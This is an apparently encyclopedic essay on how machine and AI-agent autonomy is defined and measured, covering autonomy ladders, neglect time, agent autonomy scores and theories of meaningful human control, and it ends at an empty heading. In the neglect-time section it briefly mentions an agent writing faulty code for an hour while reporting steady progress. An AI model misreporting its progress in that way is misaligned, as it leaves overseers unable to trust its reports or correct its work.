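# Degrees of machine autonomy and the meaning of human control

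## What does it mean for a machine to act on its own?

Machine autonomy is the extent to which a machine operates without human involvement. It comes in degrees. Examples include a heating system that switches itself on at night, a spacecraft that turns its own solar panels towards the sun, and a computer program that works on a software fault while its user sleeps. Automation is the older and wider term, and covers any machine that does something a person would otherwise do, whether or not the machine makes choices. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers mean different things by autonomy, so the claim that a system is "fully autonomous" can be true in one sense and false in another.

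### Feedback

The simplest self-regulating machines use feedback, in which two or more changing systems influence each other in a loop. Åström and Murray (2006), in a textbook on control engineering, give the centrifugal governor of the 1780s as an early example. The shaft of a steam engine spins a pair of metal balls on hinged arms. When the load lightens and the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards, and a linkage closes the throttle. The engine slows, the balls fall back and the throttle opens again. This keeps the speed roughly constant as the load changes, without a person adjusting the throttle.

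A thermostat works the same way. It measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the temperature on the dial and switches the heating on or off depending on the difference. Åström and Murray point out that this description is slightly too simple, because heaters and sensors respond with a delay, so a good thermostat switches off slightly before the room reaches the target. Feedback that ignores such delays can make a system swing back and forth or move further and further from its target. Engineers call this loop of measuring, computing and acting "control". The thermostat controls the room in this sense, but the term doesn't specify who, if anyone, controls the thermostat.

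### Acting automatically and choosing

A thermostat acts without a person and even has something like a goal, but it fails the formal test of agency in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022). The test counts a system as an agent if it would change its policy, meaning its rule for acting, if its actions affected the world differently. In the paper's thermostat example, somebody alters the heater so that it cools. The thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, and leaves it on as the room gets colder. The paper's worked example of a system that passes is a mouse on ice between two squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time and otherwise in the left-hand one, and the ice sends the mouse the wrong way one time in four. Going right therefore finds the cheese on 70% of tries and going left on 30%. If the odds on the cheese are reversed and the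 mouse has time to learn this, it goes left.

If the thermostat's designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would have built a different thermostat. The thermostat and its design process, taken together, do adapt, so the pair counts as an agent. Much of the apparent purpose in a simple machine is therefore that of the people who built it. Kenton and colleagues regard the pair's agency as an insight rather than a problem.

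Not everyone would draw the line here. *Agents and Devices* (2018) follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in treating the thermostat as a borderline case, because "start heating when the temperature drops" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple descriptions of it. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether a system has agency always depends on where an observer draws its boundary and what the observer takes its goal to be. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) sets a stricter standard, reserving agency for systems that model the world, compare the consequences of alternative actions and select the one that best serves their goals. That is close to what "choosing" ordinarily means, and a thermostat does none of it. The test of altering what a machine's actions do is more practical than these standards because somebody can carry it out.

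### How an AI agent works

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) find no standard definition of the term, even among the leading companies. OpenAI emphasizes that agents accomplish tasks independently, while Anthropic emphasizes that the model directs its own process and tool use.

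The model is usually a large language model, a program with billions of numerical settings, called weights, that takes in text and produces more text. It can do nothing else by itself. Tools are functions outside the model that search the web, open a file, run code or send an email. Ordinary software connects the model to these tools. Suppose a user wants to know why a website will not load on phones. The software passes the model this request and a description of each tool. The model produces a tool call, a short piece of text in a fixed format that names a tool and the details it needs, such as which file to open. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the text. The model then processes the whole text again and produces another call, perhaps to change a line and run a test. If the test fails, the software adds the error message to the text, and the next attempt starts from there.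 The cycle ends when the model produces an answer instead of a call, when it hits a limit on time or money, or when the software is set to stop and wait for a person.

Like the thermostat, the agent runs on feedback. But the thermostat makes only one comparison before it acts, while the agent's model can write out a plan, compare two options and drop the one that has just failed.

The weights are set during training, which is a separate phase from use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains one common training method using the example of a thermostat that learns. At first it switches the heater on and off at random. Each action earns a numerical reward, and the training procedure shifts the thermostat's rule for when to heat towards actions that earned more. After many rounds, it has a sensible rule, such as heating whenever the room is below 70°F. Developers can then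 stop the training and install the rule, which no longer changes. Language models go through the same two phases on a much larger scale. In use, their weights normally stay fixed, and only the text in front of the model changes during a task. That text is gone when the task ends unless the software saves some of it.

For this reason, Kenton and colleagues hold that a trained policy is generally not an agent, because it no longer adapts after training. This seems right for a network that has learned one game, but it fits a language model less well. If a tool starts behaving differently, a user or an error message can describe the change in words, and the model can then act differently within the same task without any change to its weights. People also pass the test this way, when somebody tells them what has changed.

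### Four senses of autonomy

In the most common engineering sense, an autonomous machine works without an operator. This can be a modest achievement. Totschnig (2019) observes in *Fully autonomous AI* that assembly-line robots perform delicate tasks reliably because people have meticulously prepared their surroundings. This preparation removes the surprises that a supervisor would otherwise have to deal with.

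Others have in mind a machine that chooses how to reach a goal somebody gives it. *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft* (Baker, Wojcik and Phillips, 2025) gives the example of a robotic vacuum cleaner, which is autonomous because it replaces the owner's decisions about when and where to vacuum, not because it vacuums, which any vacuum cleaner does. AI agents have a good deal of this kind of autonomy, because the user typically names a result and leaves the steps to the model.

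A much stronger claim is that a machine sets its own goals. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) report in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* that some researchers want to define autonomy this way. An agent that decides to install a missing program is clearly still choosing a means, because it gave itself the new task only to finish the old one. The boundary between choosing means and setting goals blurs as instructions get vaguer. Someone who tells an agent to "make the company more profitable" lets the machine choose nearly every goal worth arguing about.

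Autonomy can also mean not depending on people for power, repair or money. Bradshaw and colleagues distinguish self-directedness, or freedom from outside control, from self-sufficiency, or a machine's capacity to take care of itself, and they insist that neither guarantees the other. They apply self-sufficiency mainly to competence at a job. Material self-sufficiency, in which a machine pays for its own electricity and replaces its own broken parts, matters most to the posthumanist writers who expect machines to become independent of humanity.

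A satellite can be autonomous in some respects and dependent in others. In the design that Baker and colleagues sketch, a sensor registers a fall in the current from the solar panels, and a controller turns the panels until the current recovers. An outer loop receives a warning that the craft is about to enter the Earth's shadow and locks the panels in place until it comes out again. A circuit breaker opens automatically when the current climbs too high. None of this needs an operator, and the power comes from the sun. But the satellite receives its goals through a command channel, and its choice of means, at this level, amounts to a short table of conditions and responses. When the motor that turns the panels wears out, the satellite cannot build another. It is therefore highly autonomous in operation and power, much less so in repair and choice of means, and not at all in setting goals.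 An AI agent in a data centre, by contrast, has great latitude in choosing means but depends completely on people for electricity, hardware and money.

Any rating of a machine's autonomy applies only to a particular task in a particular setting. Bradshaw and colleagues consider the household thermostat highly self-sufficient and self-directed, but note that it was not designed to work outdoors in Antarctica.

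### Autonomy, agency and capability

Two neighbouring ideas need separating from autonomy. Capability is how well a system performs tasks. Agency is the capacity to form an aim and act on it, which depends on what actions are available. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, pull agency and autonomy apart with a pair of cases. One agent can call a calculator and nothing else, but it runs all day in the background, working through large volumes of sums that no one supervises. Another has many tools and keeps stopping to ask its user for feedback. The calculator agent has less agency and more autonomy than the one that asks. (Feng and colleagues use "intention" loosely here, for whatever sets an action going, so as not to have to decide whether software truly intends anything.)

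A developer can limit an agent's agency, for example by taking away its web browser, or its autonomy, for example by making it wait for approval. Either can be reduced without changing the other. Which limit does more for safety depends on the case. The calculator agent can do little harm even if nobody supervises it, whereas the safety of the well-equipped agent depends on how carefully its user answers it.

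Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a mediocre one can run alone on simple, well-defined work. NASA's early Mars rovers are an example. According to Bradshaw and colleagues, the rovers could do more by themselves than NASA let them, but a large team of engineers micromanaged them because a failure would have been so costly. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance, and call the opposite mistake, giving a machine more freedom than its competence warrants, over-trust.

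Autonomy and capability are distinct but related. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99 times in 100, its errors are independent, and it cannot recover from them. It will finish a hundred-step task about 37% of the time, and few people would let it attempt one unsupervised. Capability limits how much autonomy it makes sense to grant, and developers decide how far below that limit to stay. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) also treats autonomy as a separate property, but expects the two to increase together in practice because better reasoning lets an agent get around obstacles without human guidance.

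Feng and colleagues measure an agent's autonomy by how involved its "user" is, and that user can be another AI system. An agent supervised at every step by another program would therefore count as having little autonomy, even if no person were involved. Judging whether people are in control also requires checking whether the user is a person.

### The autonomy of persons

Philosophers used the word first, to mean self-government. For Immanuel Kant, a will is autonomous when it gives itself its own law, acting on principles that it could will every rational being to follow. This ties autonomy to morality, and someone who merely obeys orders or appetite does not have it. Procedural accounts drop the moral content and focus on how people relate to their own motives. Harry Frankfurt's work is the usual starting point. A smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes to be rid of the craving is, when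 lighting up, moved by a desire that he or she does not endorse, and to that extent is not self-governing. Philosophers have long disputed what the right relation to one's own desires and values is, and Battaglia (2026), in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, notes a wide range of competing accounts.

Most engineers do not claim that their machines choose their own goals. Totschnig's *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020) describes the engineering use of "autonomous" as oddly weak by philosophical standards, because it assumes the machine has a fixed goal and asks only whether it can pursue that goal unguided. Many writers on the future of AI think a machine could not have the stronger kind of autonomy. They argue that a rational agent would never change its final goal, because doing so would be a bad way to achieve the goal it has now. Totschnig replies that this argument rests on questionable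 assumptions about what goals and values are, and that a general AI might well revise its final goal as its understanding of the world develops. The two sides disagree about whether an agent's final goal can remain unaffected by everything else it learns. Both sides' arguments are conceptual, and they are hard to apply to present language models because developers train these models without writing a single final goal into them.

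Wheeler's *Autonomy* discusses a proposal by the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden that autonomy is a matter of degree and depends on three things: how far a system's own past experience has shaped its behaviour, how far its inner mechanisms arose by self-organisation rather than outside design, and how far it can reflect on those mechanisms and change them. A language model with fixed weights scores low on the first once it is in use, since every copy starts each task from the same weights. Wheeler thinks that even a high score on all three is not enough for full autonomy, which also requires an agent to arrive at its own life-plan and revise it in the light of experience. For self-driving cars and autonomous weapons he uses a milder sense, in which a system is autonomous if people have ceded to it a significant degree of control within its domain, so a car can be autonomous without being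 able to choose whether to drive.

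## How are degrees of machine autonomy measured?

Most attempts to measure autonomy put a machine on a ladder of numbered levels. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, drew up the ladder from which many later ones descend. They were reviewing how people control underwater vehicles, and the vehicles' mechanical arms, from a distance. In the version that Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000, the ten levels are roughly these:

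1. The person does everything.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer recommends one.
5. The computer recommends one and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time.
7. The computer carries it out, then tells the person.
8. The computer carries it out and tells the person only if asked.
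9. The computer carries it out and tells the person only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides and does everything, and ignores the person.

The ladder ranks machines by how much say a person has in a decision, but its steps are uneven. Levels 2 to 4 all leave the person to choose and act. If the operator doesn't respond, a level 5 machine waits, while a level 6 machine goes ahead. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the operator is told afterwards. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, keeps only the steps that change who acts. Lassiter and Bent list its four grades: the system recommends, acts if a person approves (human in the loop), acts unless a person stops it (human on the loop), or acts with no person involved.

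Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also graded four functions separately instead of giving each system one overall level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A bedside heart monitor reads the patient's rhythm and recognises a dangerous pattern without help, so it rates high on the first two functions. If it then only sounds an alarm, it rates low on the other two. An implanted defibrillator does the same sensing and also delivers the shock. A single overall number would not show that the two devices are equally automated on the first two functions.

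### Where the machine works and how hard the job is

Unlike the ten levels, the driving levels in J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International, take the machine's surroundings into account. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) identifies three things that separate these levels: who drives, who takes over when something goes wrong, and where the system may operate. At level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed, and at level 2 with both, while the driver watches the road throughout. At level 3 the car drives itself, but the driver must take over when prompted. At level 4 the car handles its own failures, for example by pulling over, as long as it stays within its operating domain (the roads, speeds and weather it was designed for). Level 5 has no such limits.

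A level 4 rating means little without the operating domain it applies to. A slow shuttle on a fenced campus and a taxi that crosses a large city at night can both be level 4. A level 3 motorway system may well handle harder traffic than the shuttle, despite its lower rating.

ALFUS, a scheme for unmanned vehicles from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, combines the complexity of the mission, the difficulty of the surroundings and the machine's independence from people. It rates a robot that crosses a collapsed building unaided higher than one that crosses an empty car park unaided, even though both are equally independent. This keeps trivial machines away from the top of the scale, which seems right, but it also mixes autonomy with capability. A low combined score could mean that people intervened a lot or that the job was easy, and readers need the separate figures to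 tell which.

### Scales for AI systems

Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, extends the driving levels to artificial agents in general, with examples for each level. At level 0, a factory arm repeats fixed motions even when the part is missing. At level 1, a grammar checker changes nothing until the writer approves. At level 2, a robot vacuum cleans alone but needs help with new obstacles. At level 3, a surgical robot sutures by itself and calls the surgeon back if there is unexpected bleeding. At level 4, a warehouse robot works in a fenced building, and supervisors can override it. At level 5, a digital agronomist runs planting, irrigation and harvest and revises its own long-term strategy. The examples do not always fit their levels. Mirsky keeps grammar checkers at level 1, for instance, while noting that many now correct errors without asking.

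Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind included an autonomy scale in "Levels of AGI" (2023), a paper mainly about how capable and general AI systems are. Lassiter and Bent describe the scale's five roles for the AI. As a tool, it automates small parts of a task that a person fully controls. As a consultant, it does substantial work, but only when asked. A collaborator is an equal partner, and an expert drives the work while a person gives guidance or does some of the sub-tasks. The top role, "agent", means fully autonomous AI, a narrower meaning than usual. Morris and colleagues attach a typical risk to each of the lower four roles: people lose skills by relying on tools, recommendation systems manipulate them, they grow attached to digital companions, and expert systems displace them from jobs in large numbers. They expect higher levels of autonomy to become available as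 capability grows.

Feng and colleagues grade autonomy by the user's role, while Morris and colleagues grade it by the AI's. The two scales use some of the same words at different levels. For example, "consultant" is the AI's role at level 2 for Morris and colleagues, but the user's role at level 3 for Feng and colleagues. To show that the level is a design choice, Feng and colleagues keep the model, the tools and the request, a report on the use of generative AI in the United States, the same at every level.

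At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the work and does the searching while the agent suggests search terms and summarises articles on request. At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The user and the agent divide the tasks and share a plan that the user can edit, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time. At level 3 the agent plans and does the work, and consults the user about which literature to pursue. The user can pause it and ask for changes, but may have no way to take over directly. At level 4 the user is an approver. The agent chooses its own sources and data, and returns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or needs approval for a decision. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can only read the log and press an emergency off-switch.

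An agent that accepts messages partway through a job does not qualify for Level 5, the top level. This excludes many agents that companies advertise as fully autonomous. Feng and colleagues doubt that Level 5 agents are worth the risk in most cases. The exceptions they allow are closed test environments and tasks so complex that a person's interventions would make the result worse.

### One agent on three scales

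Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a website that will not load on phones. The agent reads the code, chooses a fix, and edits and tests it in a separate copy of the site without asking anyone. The user can watch and interrupt. Before publishing the fix on the live site, the agent shows it to the user and waits for approval. It also stops if it needs a password. Later the user gets tired of approving fixes and turns off the approval step.

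| Scale | With approval | Approval switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank (1–10) | 7 for edits to the copy, 5 for publishing | 7 for both |
| Mirsky (0–5) | 4 within the copy, 1 for the live site | 4 for both |
| Feng and colleagues (1–5) | 4 | 4 |

Publishing is in the middle of the ten-level ladder, because the agent makes one proposal and carries it out once approved. On the scale adapted from driving, it is near the bottom. On the live site, the agent is like the grammar checker, which changes nothing by itself, but within the copy it has full autonomy under constraints. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the whole arrangement is one level below the top, because the agent needs the user only when it is blocked or when an action is consequential.

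Switching off the approval is the most important change for people who rely on the website. It moves publishing up two levels on one scale and three on another. On a strict reading of the user roles, it makes no difference because the agent still stops for passwords. The scales disagree because one measures a person's say over a single action, another the agent's freedom within a domain, and another the person's part in the whole job.

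### Neglect time

Robotics offers a measure in minutes. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time (NT), the time it can work acceptably with nobody attending to it. Interaction time (IT) is how long each human intervention takes. In a full cycle of NT + IT minutes, each robot uses IT minutes of somebody's attention. One person can therefore run, at most,

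(NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

robots, a number called the fan-out. If a robot works for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help, it takes up 2 minutes in every 12, or a sixth of one person's attention. One person can run six. The "+1" is there because the other five keep working while the person helps the sixth.

Neglect time depends on the setting and on the standard of work considered acceptable. In a crowded corridor, where the same robot can be left alone for only 4 minutes, the fan-out drops to three. Fan-out also depends on the controls. If a better display cuts each intervention to 1 minute, one person can run eleven of the original robots, even though the robots behave as before. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) therefore considers the robot's autonomy and the interface design together when calculating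 how many robots a person can manage.

Interaction time is hard to measure directly because part of an intervention is thinking. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood instead measure how long robots stay active and how many a person can run, and calculate the interaction effort from those.

The formula also assumes an ideal operator. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, point out that it assumes the person switches smoothly from one robot to the next, with no false alarms. In practice, two robots may need help at once, so one has to wait. The person also has to work out what each robot has been doing. The fan-out of six in the first example is therefore an upper limit. If catching up on each robot takes an extra minute, the interaction time rises to 3 minutes and the fan-out falls to four.

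One can also apply neglect time to AI agents, and a programmer who runs several at once is in much the same position as the robot operator. But to measure it, someone has to be able to tell when the work has stopped being acceptable. That is easy when a robot is stuck against a wall, but harder with an agent, which can write faulty code for an hour while reporting steady progress.

### Measuring from code and behaviour

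Cihon and colleagues rated agents without running them, which is cheaper and avoids the risk of damage during testing. They inspected ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for assembling agents out of language models, and scored each one low, middle or high on five attributes. Two concern impact: what actions the system can take, and whether it runs in a sealed-off environment. Three concern oversight: whether the exchanges between its agents have a fixed limit, whether the agents consult a person, and whether anyone can see what they are doing. Many of these attributes can be checked in the application's settings. For example, AutoGen's setting for human input can be "always", "terminate" or "never".

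Eight of the ten applications could run arbitrary code. Seven were rated "high" on human involvement, which on this scale means that their agents never consult the user. All ten kept logs or something better. Developers mostly kept AutoGen's default settings, so whoever chooses the defaults has a lot of influence over how much supervision agents get. One application, Composio, consistently overrode the default that keeps an agent's code inside a protective container.

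Three researchers did the scoring. Their overall agreement was 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.65 on human involvement but only 0.30 on the actions a system can take. The low agreement on actions is a serious weakness because that attribute most limits the harm an agent could do. Developers can add their own tools, which someone reading the AutoGen settings might miss.

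Even a correct reading of the code can leave it unclear how autonomous a system is. For example, one agent can chat with the user while a dozen others work under it with no human input. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that seeks approval after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that seeks it only after trying several ways of finding information. They suggest the answer may depend on which kinds of action need approval.

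Feng and colleagues object that code does not capture how an agent and its user interact. They propose an "assisted evaluation," in which the tester first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no user. If the agent reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. If it falls short, the tester adds a user who only approves or rejects, then one who also gives feedback, and so on down the levels until the agent reaches that rate.

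This test is hard to reconcile with their view that autonomy is separate from capability. An incompetent agent built never to consult anyone is fully autonomous by their definition, but it fails the first round and so cannot count as level 5. The test is a useful measure of the least help an agent needs to succeed, but the same agent would get a higher level on easier tasks.

A company that runs agents can measure their autonomy by observing them in use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) records how long the company's coding agent, Claude Code, works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. Anthropic calls this an imperfect proxy. A more capable model may even appear less autonomous because it finishes the same work sooner. Anthropic also had its own model score individual tool calls from 1 to 10, once for autonomy and once for risk. Trading cryptocurrency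 automatically averaged 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk, while fetching patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Separate scores are useful because closely directed work can still be dangerous. But each score is based on a single call in isolation, and a person may be checking the results where Anthropic cannot see.

Several proposals from 2026 count human interventions but divide the count by different totals. *HAS-Bench* (2026) divides the number of steps people take by the total number of steps. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), on AI systems for chemistry, divides the number of mandatory human checks by the number of consequential decisions. Suppose the website agent takes 99 steps and the user takes one, approving the fix. People then take 1% of the steps, but if publishing is the only consequential decision, the rate of human checks is 100%. The second figure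 seems closer to what people mean by control, but someone has to judge which decisions are consequential.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) avoids the choice of denominator by reporting the share of tasks an agent completes when people may intervene at most *k* times. If two agents each complete 80% of their tasks with unlimited help, but one completes 70% and the other 30% with no help (*k* = 0), they are equally capable at the tasks but differ in autonomy. An agent needs approval only for actions that break a security policy, so the result also depends on how strict the policy is. Among the 2026 measures, this one comes nearest to separating capability from autonomy.

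None of these counts shows whether the agent started the work itself. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), written for supply chains, tracks how often a system takes the initiative and how often it consults someone else, then combines the two into a single score. If both carry equal weight, a system that starts every task itself but always consults someone could get the same score as one that never does either. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) scores seven dimensions from 0 to 5, once for work a user has requested and once for idle periods with no user or task. An agent that works for hours on request but does nothing between requests would get very different scores for the two.

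### The case against levels

The US military spent years trying to use levels of autonomy to plan its research. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board, a committee of independent advisers to the Secretary of Defense, advised the military to stop debating how to define them. The board's task force had heard from several organisations that wanted levels to guide new designs. According to Bradshaw and colleagues, who quote the report at length, the members unanimously considered the definitions irrelevant to the real problems.

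The board objected partly to the misuse of Sheridan's levels. They described how a person and a computer shared a task, but planners had turned them into a roadmap on which each level was a harder engineering goal than the one below. The deeper objection is that a mission consists of many functions. Some run at the same time, and each can divide the work between person and computer differently from one minute to the next. For example, a surveillance drone may hold its own height and course while a person steers the camera and software marks vehicles for the person to check. If the radio link fails, the aircraft flies home by itself. No single level describes the whole drone. The board's definition, which Bornstein (2015) reproduces in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, ties autonomy to "a particular action of a system".

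Bradshaw and colleagues list seven further objections. The most damaging is that ladders rank actions by autonomy, yet it is not always clear which of two actions is more autonomous. Ladders also treat different kinds of work as equivalent, and they lead designers to think of simultaneous activities as a sequence. They give little guidance on teamwork, where the point is to help each other rather than divide up duties.

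The historian and engineer David Mindell reached a similar view in *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015), based on how machines have been used in the deep sea, the air, war and space. He rejects the idea that machines progress in a line from remote control to full autonomy. In his account, people's work moves and changes as machines improve, but the machines still depend on human plans and decisions.

Some of these objections apply more to careless use of levels than to the levels themselves. J3016 assigns its number to a driving feature in use, so one car can be at level 2 on one road and level 3 on another. The ten-level scale works well enough for a single decision, such as whether to publish a fix, but causes problems when a buyer, a regulator or a journalist wants one number for the whole machine. The objection about order is harder to answer. If one agent can run any code but must ask first,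 and another can use only three tools but never asks, which is more autonomous depends on what the ranking is for.

### What more dimensions can repair

Grading autonomy on several dimensions answers part of the critics' case. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's four functions account for different kinds of work, and an operating domain specifies the setting. In *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering*, Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues (2026) accept the critics' main point and make an agent's level depend on the task, the context and how people and agents collaborate. The same agent can therefore have different levels on the same day. They then consider four kinds of authority: to carry out a task, to break it into parts, to start new tasks, and to reorganise the collaboration itself.

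Four yes-or-no authorities allow sixteen combinations. Hasan and colleagues reduce these to five levels that cover only four of the combinations, because the two lowest levels both grant no authority and differ only in whether the agent may make suggestions. The scale has no level for a backup program that starts itself when a disk is nearly full but cannot reorganise its work into sub-tasks. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* also condenses its results, averaging seven dimensions into one figure for requested work and one for idle periods, although its most informative result is the full set of scores.

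Averaging scores is particularly risky where one bad feature is enough to cause harm. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores twelve dimensions of risk from 1 to 3, including autonomy, the reach of the agent's actions and whether anyone can undo them. An agent with eleven 1s and a single 3 averages about 1.2, which looks safe, but ARC puts it in the high-risk tier because any 3 is enough. This rule catches an otherwise low-risk agent whose mistakes are irreversible. However, because long-term memory scores 3, the rule also puts a read-only assistant that remembers past conversations in the same tier as an agent with full authority to move money. ARC also takes Feng and colleagues' levels as a separate input, and level 5 triggers the high-risk tier by itself.

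A profile of machine autonomy, however many dimensions it has, does not capture how the machine's work and the person's work affect each other. When an agent takes over writing code, the programmer's remaining work shifts to reading the agent's code and judging whether to trust it. For this reason, Bradshaw and colleagues regard the belief that machines simply substitute for people as another myth of autonomy. A profile can record that the agent now writes the code, but finding out whether the programmer and agent work better or worse as a pair requires studying them together.

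### Levels as permissions

Scales of autonomy are more useful as limits on what a machine may do. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, digital documents that state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and surroundings. The developer would submit the agent to an outside body with an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The outside body would run its own tests before issuing the certificate. The developer would have to renew it if the agent was given a new tool or used in a new setting. Developers could also use certificates to choose agents that work well together, since a group of only level 1 agents would wait for instructions and a group of only level 5 agents might hardly communicate.

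*Soei* (2026), a design for coding agents, goes further by granting autonomy levels separately for each class of task. At the lowest level, the agent only suggests code, and a person applies every change. At the highest, it merges and deploys code within a policy set by people, who review an audit afterwards. The agent earns each level by meeting set targets on test tasks, and loses it automatically if, say, a new version of the model makes more errors. This answers much of the criticism of autonomy ladders, since each level applies to an agent doing one kind of work and is based on current evidence.

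A certified level limits only how an agent interacts with its user, so it is an uncertain guide to the harm the agent can do. Feng and colleagues judge the risks to be similar for an agent that earns money entirely by itself (level 5) and one that can do so only after a user clicks to approve (level 4).

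## What does it mean for a person to control a machine?

The most direct form of control is manual. A driver with hands on the wheel decides each movement of the car, sees the result and corrects it. In supervisory control, a person directs and oversees an automatic system that does the work. Thomas Sheridan, who helped devise the ten-level ladder, divided the supervisor's job into five functions: planning the task, teaching the computer the plan, monitoring the work, intervening if something goes wrong, and learning from the result. A pilot with an autopilot chooses a route, enters it, watches the instruments, takes over if the aircraft strays, and may set the system up differently on the next flight. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) applies the same five functions to AI agents.

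Engineers also classify these arrangements by the person's place in the loop of sensing, deciding and acting. A payment system that holds each large transfer until a clerk releases it has a human in the loop. Cruise control has a human on the loop, since the driver can switch it off at any time. When the human is out of the loop, nobody can intervene. An airbag works this way, because it inflates faster than anyone could react. Baum and colleagues describe a more recent addition, the human over the loop, who sets a system's goals and limits before it acts.

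Nobody controls an airbag during a crash, but few people would call it out of control. Engineers chose the conditions under which it inflates, tested it, and are accountable if it inflates during normal driving.

### The operator and the light

A person can also be in the loop and control almost nothing. Suppose an operator's whole job is to press a button when a light goes on. The machine cannot act until the operator presses the button, so the machine would be at level 5 on the ten-level ladder. But the operator doesn't know what the light means and never has grounds for refusing, so a simple switch could do the same job.

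Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, take this example from Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre's writing on autonomous weapons. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the treaty debate on those weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that such an operator lacks the information and options to influence what matters. Even someone who makes a real difference to the outcome may lack control if the situation is too much for a person to handle or they misjudge what the machine can do.

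Buijsman and Veluwenkamp observe in *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong* that people often cannot independently check a system's output before acting on it. They suggest building in two kinds of warning: information that the system is unreliable in a particular case, and separate evidence that its answer is wrong. An operator would have a reason to hesitate if, for example, a light turned amber because a sensor was dirty, or a second sensor disagreed with the first.

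### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use a theory of how people control their own actions to explain what the operator is missing. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published this theory in 1998. It is compatibilist, meaning that people can be responsible for what they do even if every action has prior causes. It holds that a person has guidance control over an action if the process, or "mechanism", that leads to the action responds to reasons and is the person's own.

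A mechanism responds to reasons if it would recognise strong reasons to act differently, and act on them, in a wide enough range of circumstances. Someone with severe agoraphobia may recognise a strong reason to go outside, such as a stranger in the street who needs help, and still be unable to act on it. A person doesn't need to be able to bring about the circumstances in which they would act differently, because those circumstances only show how the actual mechanism works. In the same way, we can know that a fuse would blow at a higher current without anyone raising the current.

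The ownership requirement rules out people whose behaviour comes from brainwashing or manipulation, even if they reason sensibly from the ideas planted in them. To own a mechanism, people must see that their choices affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for the effects. They must also have adequate evidence for both beliefs. Someone who decides an important matter by tossing a coin has accepted a random mechanism and cannot blame the coin for the result.

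### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the mechanism through which people act, much like the coin. They adapt Fischer and Ravizza's two requirements into necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

The tracking condition requires a system to respond demonstrably and verifiably to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software and machinery separate a person from the effects. The system must also respond to the relevant facts around it. The test, which comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, is whether the system would behave differently if the reasons or the facts were different. A system can fail this test while getting the right answers, as did an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. Most of the wolves in its photographs stood in snow, and the classifier was detecting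 the snow, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, both the system's capabilities and possible effects and that others may legitimately react morally to him or her because of those effects. Similarly, a driver too drunk to react is responsible for a crash because he or she decided, while sober, to drink before driving.

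The reasons a system tracks must be human, but they can belong to designers, programmers or lawmakers, not only to the operator. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think a self-driving car should follow traffic law and some unwritten conventions of the road, but possibly not one driver's peculiar interpretation of them. Which reasons are relevant is a moral question, so two people can accept the tracking condition and still disagree about whether a particular car meets it.

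A system under meaningful human control can still be used to do wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway for an unlawful attack. They consider the weapon to be under meaningful human control and the commander clearly culpable.

### A car, a shuttle and a hiring manager

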